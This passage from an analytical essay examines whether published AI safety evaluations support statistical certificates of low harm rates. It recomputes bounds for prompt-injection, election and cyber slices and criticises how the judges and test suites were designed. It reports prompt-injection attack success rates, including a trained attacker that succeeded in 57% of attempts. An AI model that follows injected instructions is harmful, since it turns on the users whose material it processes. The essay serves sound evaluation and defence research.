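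The meaning of the rate is a bigger problem, because these slices separate types of violation rather than types of request, and each rate is a share of all prompts. If 1% of the prompts concern child safety and a model answers half of those harmfully, its child-safety violation rate is 0.5%, which would pass a 1% threshold. To certify answers to child-safety requests, testers would have to calculate the rate over only the prompts that concern child safety.

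The judges are also a weak point. Two language models scored the answers, and both were among the 15 models under evaluation. Li and colleagues compared the judges with three people on 80 samples and found that they agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. But 80 samples are too few to establish how often the judges miss violations of each principle. If every sample violated exactly one principle, each principle would have four violations on average. A judge that caught all four could still miss up to 53% of such violations, at 95% confidence.

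Li and colleagues also scored the reasoning that the models wrote before their final answers. For all 15 models, the average violation was more severe in the reasoning than in the answer. Sometimes a model worked through the details of a harmful request and then refused it. The success criterion therefore has to specify which text counts, since a certificate for final answers doesn't cover reasoning that users or other programs can read.

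### Exact bounds for eight slices

Counts are available for eight slices of the Fable 5.1 evaluation. Anthropic states four of them, and the other four can be calculated from the printed rate and the number of prompts. For example, a refusal rate of 85.71% on 112 tasks means that the model didn't refuse 16. In the table, every task that the model didn't refuse counts as harmful, and all answers are treated as independent.

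Two slices cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes for a user. When a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic counts those answers separately. In two other slices, an automated attacker run by the security company Gray Swan tried to extract information about cyberattacks.

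| Slice | Harmful answers | 95% upper bound, uncorrected | Corrected for eight slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, Fable 5.1 answers | 4 of 5,471 | 0.17% | 0.22% |
| Prompt injection, older model answers | 1 of 1,653 | 0.29% | 0.43% |
| Election requests, claude.ai | 0 of 300 | 0.99% | 1.7% |
| Election requests, API | 1 of 300 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Harmful cyber questions | 0 of 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
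| Dual-use cyber questions | 2 of 100 | 6.2% | 8.7% |
| Malicious coding requests | 59 of 610 | 12% | 13% |
| Malicious computer tasks | 16 of 112 | 21% | 24% |

At a threshold of 1%, three slices pass without a correction and two pass with it. At 0.1%, none passes either way. The clean election test has 300 prompts, one more than the minimum for a single slice, so it would fail at 1% with a correction for even two slices. To certify the first row at 0.1% with the correction, Anthropic would need about 12,300 attacks with no more than four successes.

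The table includes these slices because their counts are known, so the selection doesn't favour good results. A developer issuing certificates would still have to correct for every slice it tested. Correcting for these eight slices and the 136 in the harmful-request test would raise the two prompt-injection bounds to 0.30% and 0.63%, and both slices would still pass at 1%.

The choice of interval formula also affects what a result supports. Anthropic reports the API result for elections as 99.67% harmless, plus or minus 0.66 points, which matches a standard 95% interval for one harmful answer among 300. That interval puts the harm rate between −0.33% and 0.99%. The negative lower end is impossible, and the upper end would justify certifying a harm rate below 1% when the exact test would not.

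Scores of 100% come with no margin of error. For example, the previous model, Fable 5, responded appropriately in 100% of the simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm on claude.ai. The other scores for Fable models in that test, and their margins, are consistent with a sample of 50 conversations. If Fable 5's score also comes from 50, the upper bound on the share of conversations in which it responds inappropriately is 5.8%.

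### How far the two certificates reach

The two slices that pass rely most heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. Gray Swan drew its 1,804 attacks from public competitions and grouped them into 37 scenarios. The table counts 7,124 attempts, or about four per attack. If attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is much weaker. If each scenario counted as a single observation, the upper bound would be 7.8% even if no attack succeeded.

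The malicious coding requests have the same structure, with 61 prompts run ten times each. Accounting for clustering does not change the conclusion here, because the observed rate is far above 1%.

The attacks aren't a random sample of what an attacker might try, either. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models, and Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions had not targeted. The certificates therefore cover attacks that people developed against other models.

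They also apply to a single attempt. Anthropic reports that an attacker succeeds 0.1% of the time with one try and 1.0% of the time with 15. When the model controls a computer through its screen, the rate after 15 tries is 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding. To certify resistance to persistent attackers, a developer would have to count each set of 15 attempts as one trial and would have far fewer trials.

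Gray Swan trained an automated prompt-injection attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios used to test it, and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 57% of attempts, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this a highly permissive threat model because real attackers usually can't practise on their target. An extra safeguard reduced the success rate to 13%. Still, the success rate of prompt injection against the same product ranges from 0.1% to 57%, depending on the attacker and the method.

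Anthropic points out that all the successful attacks in the 57% result came from answers by the older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests, with no successful attacks. Alone, that would give an uncorrected upper bound of 0.11%. But the safety classifier had already diverted the requests that looked most dangerous, so the 2,826 were probably easier to handle than the rest. The attempts also came from one trained attacker working on 40 scenarios. The result helps explain where the failures occur, but it doesn't support a certificate for Fable 5.1 on requests of this kind.

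### Which numbers are missing

For the 16 policy areas, readers can recover only a rough sample size from the printed margins. If a margin is 1.96 standard errors, the equivalent number of independent answers is

n ≈ 1.96² × p̂(1 − p̂)/margin².

On claude.ai, a harm rate of 0.47% with a margin of 0.08 points would correspond to about 28,000 independent answers at 95% confidence. On the API, a rate of 5.33% with a margin of 0.73 points would correspond to about 3,600. The two runs may have had different numbers of prompts or answers, or failures may have clustered more strongly on the API. Which explanation is right can't be determined from the margins alone.

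Even 28,000 answers would be too few to certify individual cells. Divided equally, they would give 250 per cell, and a cell with no harmful answers would still have an upper bound of 3.1% on its harm rate after correction for 136 slices. Certifying a harm rate of at most 1% in all 112 cells would take at least 787 independent prompts per cell, or 88,144 in total.

To test any cell, a reader would need its number of harmful answers, its number of distinct requests and the number of answers to each. If testers translated the same requests into all seven languages, the reader would also need to know which prompts are translations of each other. For example, the single-turn result for suicide and self-harm on claude.ai is 100%, but it is reported without a margin of error or sample size, so a reader cannot calculate an upper bound on the harm rate.

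Anthropic also gives no threshold for harm rates. The thresholds it discusses concern dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could run a deceptive influence campaign with less than 10% human oversight. They are part of the framework it uses to comply with California's AI transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. A version of Fable 5.1 without most of its safety training scored 28.5 and 29.5 out of 32 in two simulated campaigns, within the range linked to the influence-campaign threshold. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were close to the maximum and the people targeted were simulated.

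Anthropic has since released a newer model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of its system card, Mowshowitz (2026) asks what higher score on the biological tests would have triggered the next risk threshold. The same question applies to harm rates, because a developer that hasn't chosen the threshold τ before seeing the results can always find a value that the results meet.

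### Kaur's audit

Earlier disclosures contained even fewer usable counts. Kaur reviewed nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the newest from May 2025. Only one result, in the Claude 2 model card, gave exact numbers of both harmful cases and prompts. None of the documents described how strongly answers to related prompts were correlated. Kaur calls the review preliminary. At least one developer has since published more, in the prompt-injection counts for Fable 5.1, but for only a few slices.

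Kaur also examined eight public test suites, including AdvBench with 520 prompts, HarmBench with 400 and StrongREJECT with 313. This part of the audit uses assumed harm rates, so it assesses what each design could show and doesn't measure any model. Two of the suites don't measure harmful answers. The 250 XSTest prompts Kaur counted are safe ones that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

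In Kaur's simulations, if a new model halves a harm rate of 1%, the chance of detecting the improvement is 22.6% with AdvBench and 18.7% with HarmBench. An 80% chance would take 3,679 prompts per model. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the same prompt count and similar chances for the two suites, 24% and 20%. Certifying a single slice at a 1% threshold takes only 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have that many.

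That conclusion changes when a suite has several categories. The version of SafetyBench that Kaur counts has 300 questions in each of seven categories. If these were harmful requests, 300 questions with no harmful responses would be enough to certify a harm rate below 1% in any single category. Certifying all seven together with a Bonferroni correction would take 492 questions per category, again with no harmful responses.

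Most of Kaur's other figures are also correct, but two statements are too strong. One is that current public benchmarks, which have up to 2,100 prompts, support every claim in Kaur's list at a harm rate of 1%. The strongest claim in the list, a hundredfold shift in the odds towards safety, requires 915 prompts, so AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT are too small to support it.

The other is that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. In Kaur's comparison of a 1% harm rate with half that rate, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with one harmful answer. But both results favour the lower rate, because a model at 1% would usually give about five harmful answers. A single harmful answer favours the higher rate, but less strongly than a clean result favours the lower one, only when the higher rate is between about 0.13%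 and 0.27%. Kaur's paper mentions that a single harmful answer can favour either rate, but its abstract gives the impression that evidence of safety is outweighing evidence of danger.

### What guidance asks for

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo cites an earlier review in which only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers reported any statistics. That figure covers benchmark papers, so it doesn't show how often developers report uncertainty in system cards. Arawjo also found that two industry tools for evaluating language models, Weave and promptfoo, offered no measures of uncertainty.

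According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ask evaluators to report confidence intervals and to mitigate errors by AI judges. Arawjo objects that such calls often leave evaluators to choose the methods, and that existing advice tends to assume large benchmarks.

Requesting confidence intervals doesn't by itself solve the problem of many slices. A developer could comply by reporting a separate 95% interval for each of 112 cells. If a reader then picked out the cells whose intervals lay below 1%, that list of passes would not be corrected for multiple comparisons.

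Kaur proposes a more detailed standard, a form with 22 fields that developers would complete for each harm category. They would report the exact counts, the number of answers per prompt, the correlation within clusters and an upper bound that accounts for that correlation. They would also report how often the same procedure finds harm in a model known to be unsafe. With these entries, readers could check most of the calculations that they cannot check from the current system cards. But the upper bound on each form is set at the ordinary 95% level, with no adjustment for the other categories. Adding a field for the number of slices tested, including any left out of the publication, would let readers apply the Bonferroni correction.
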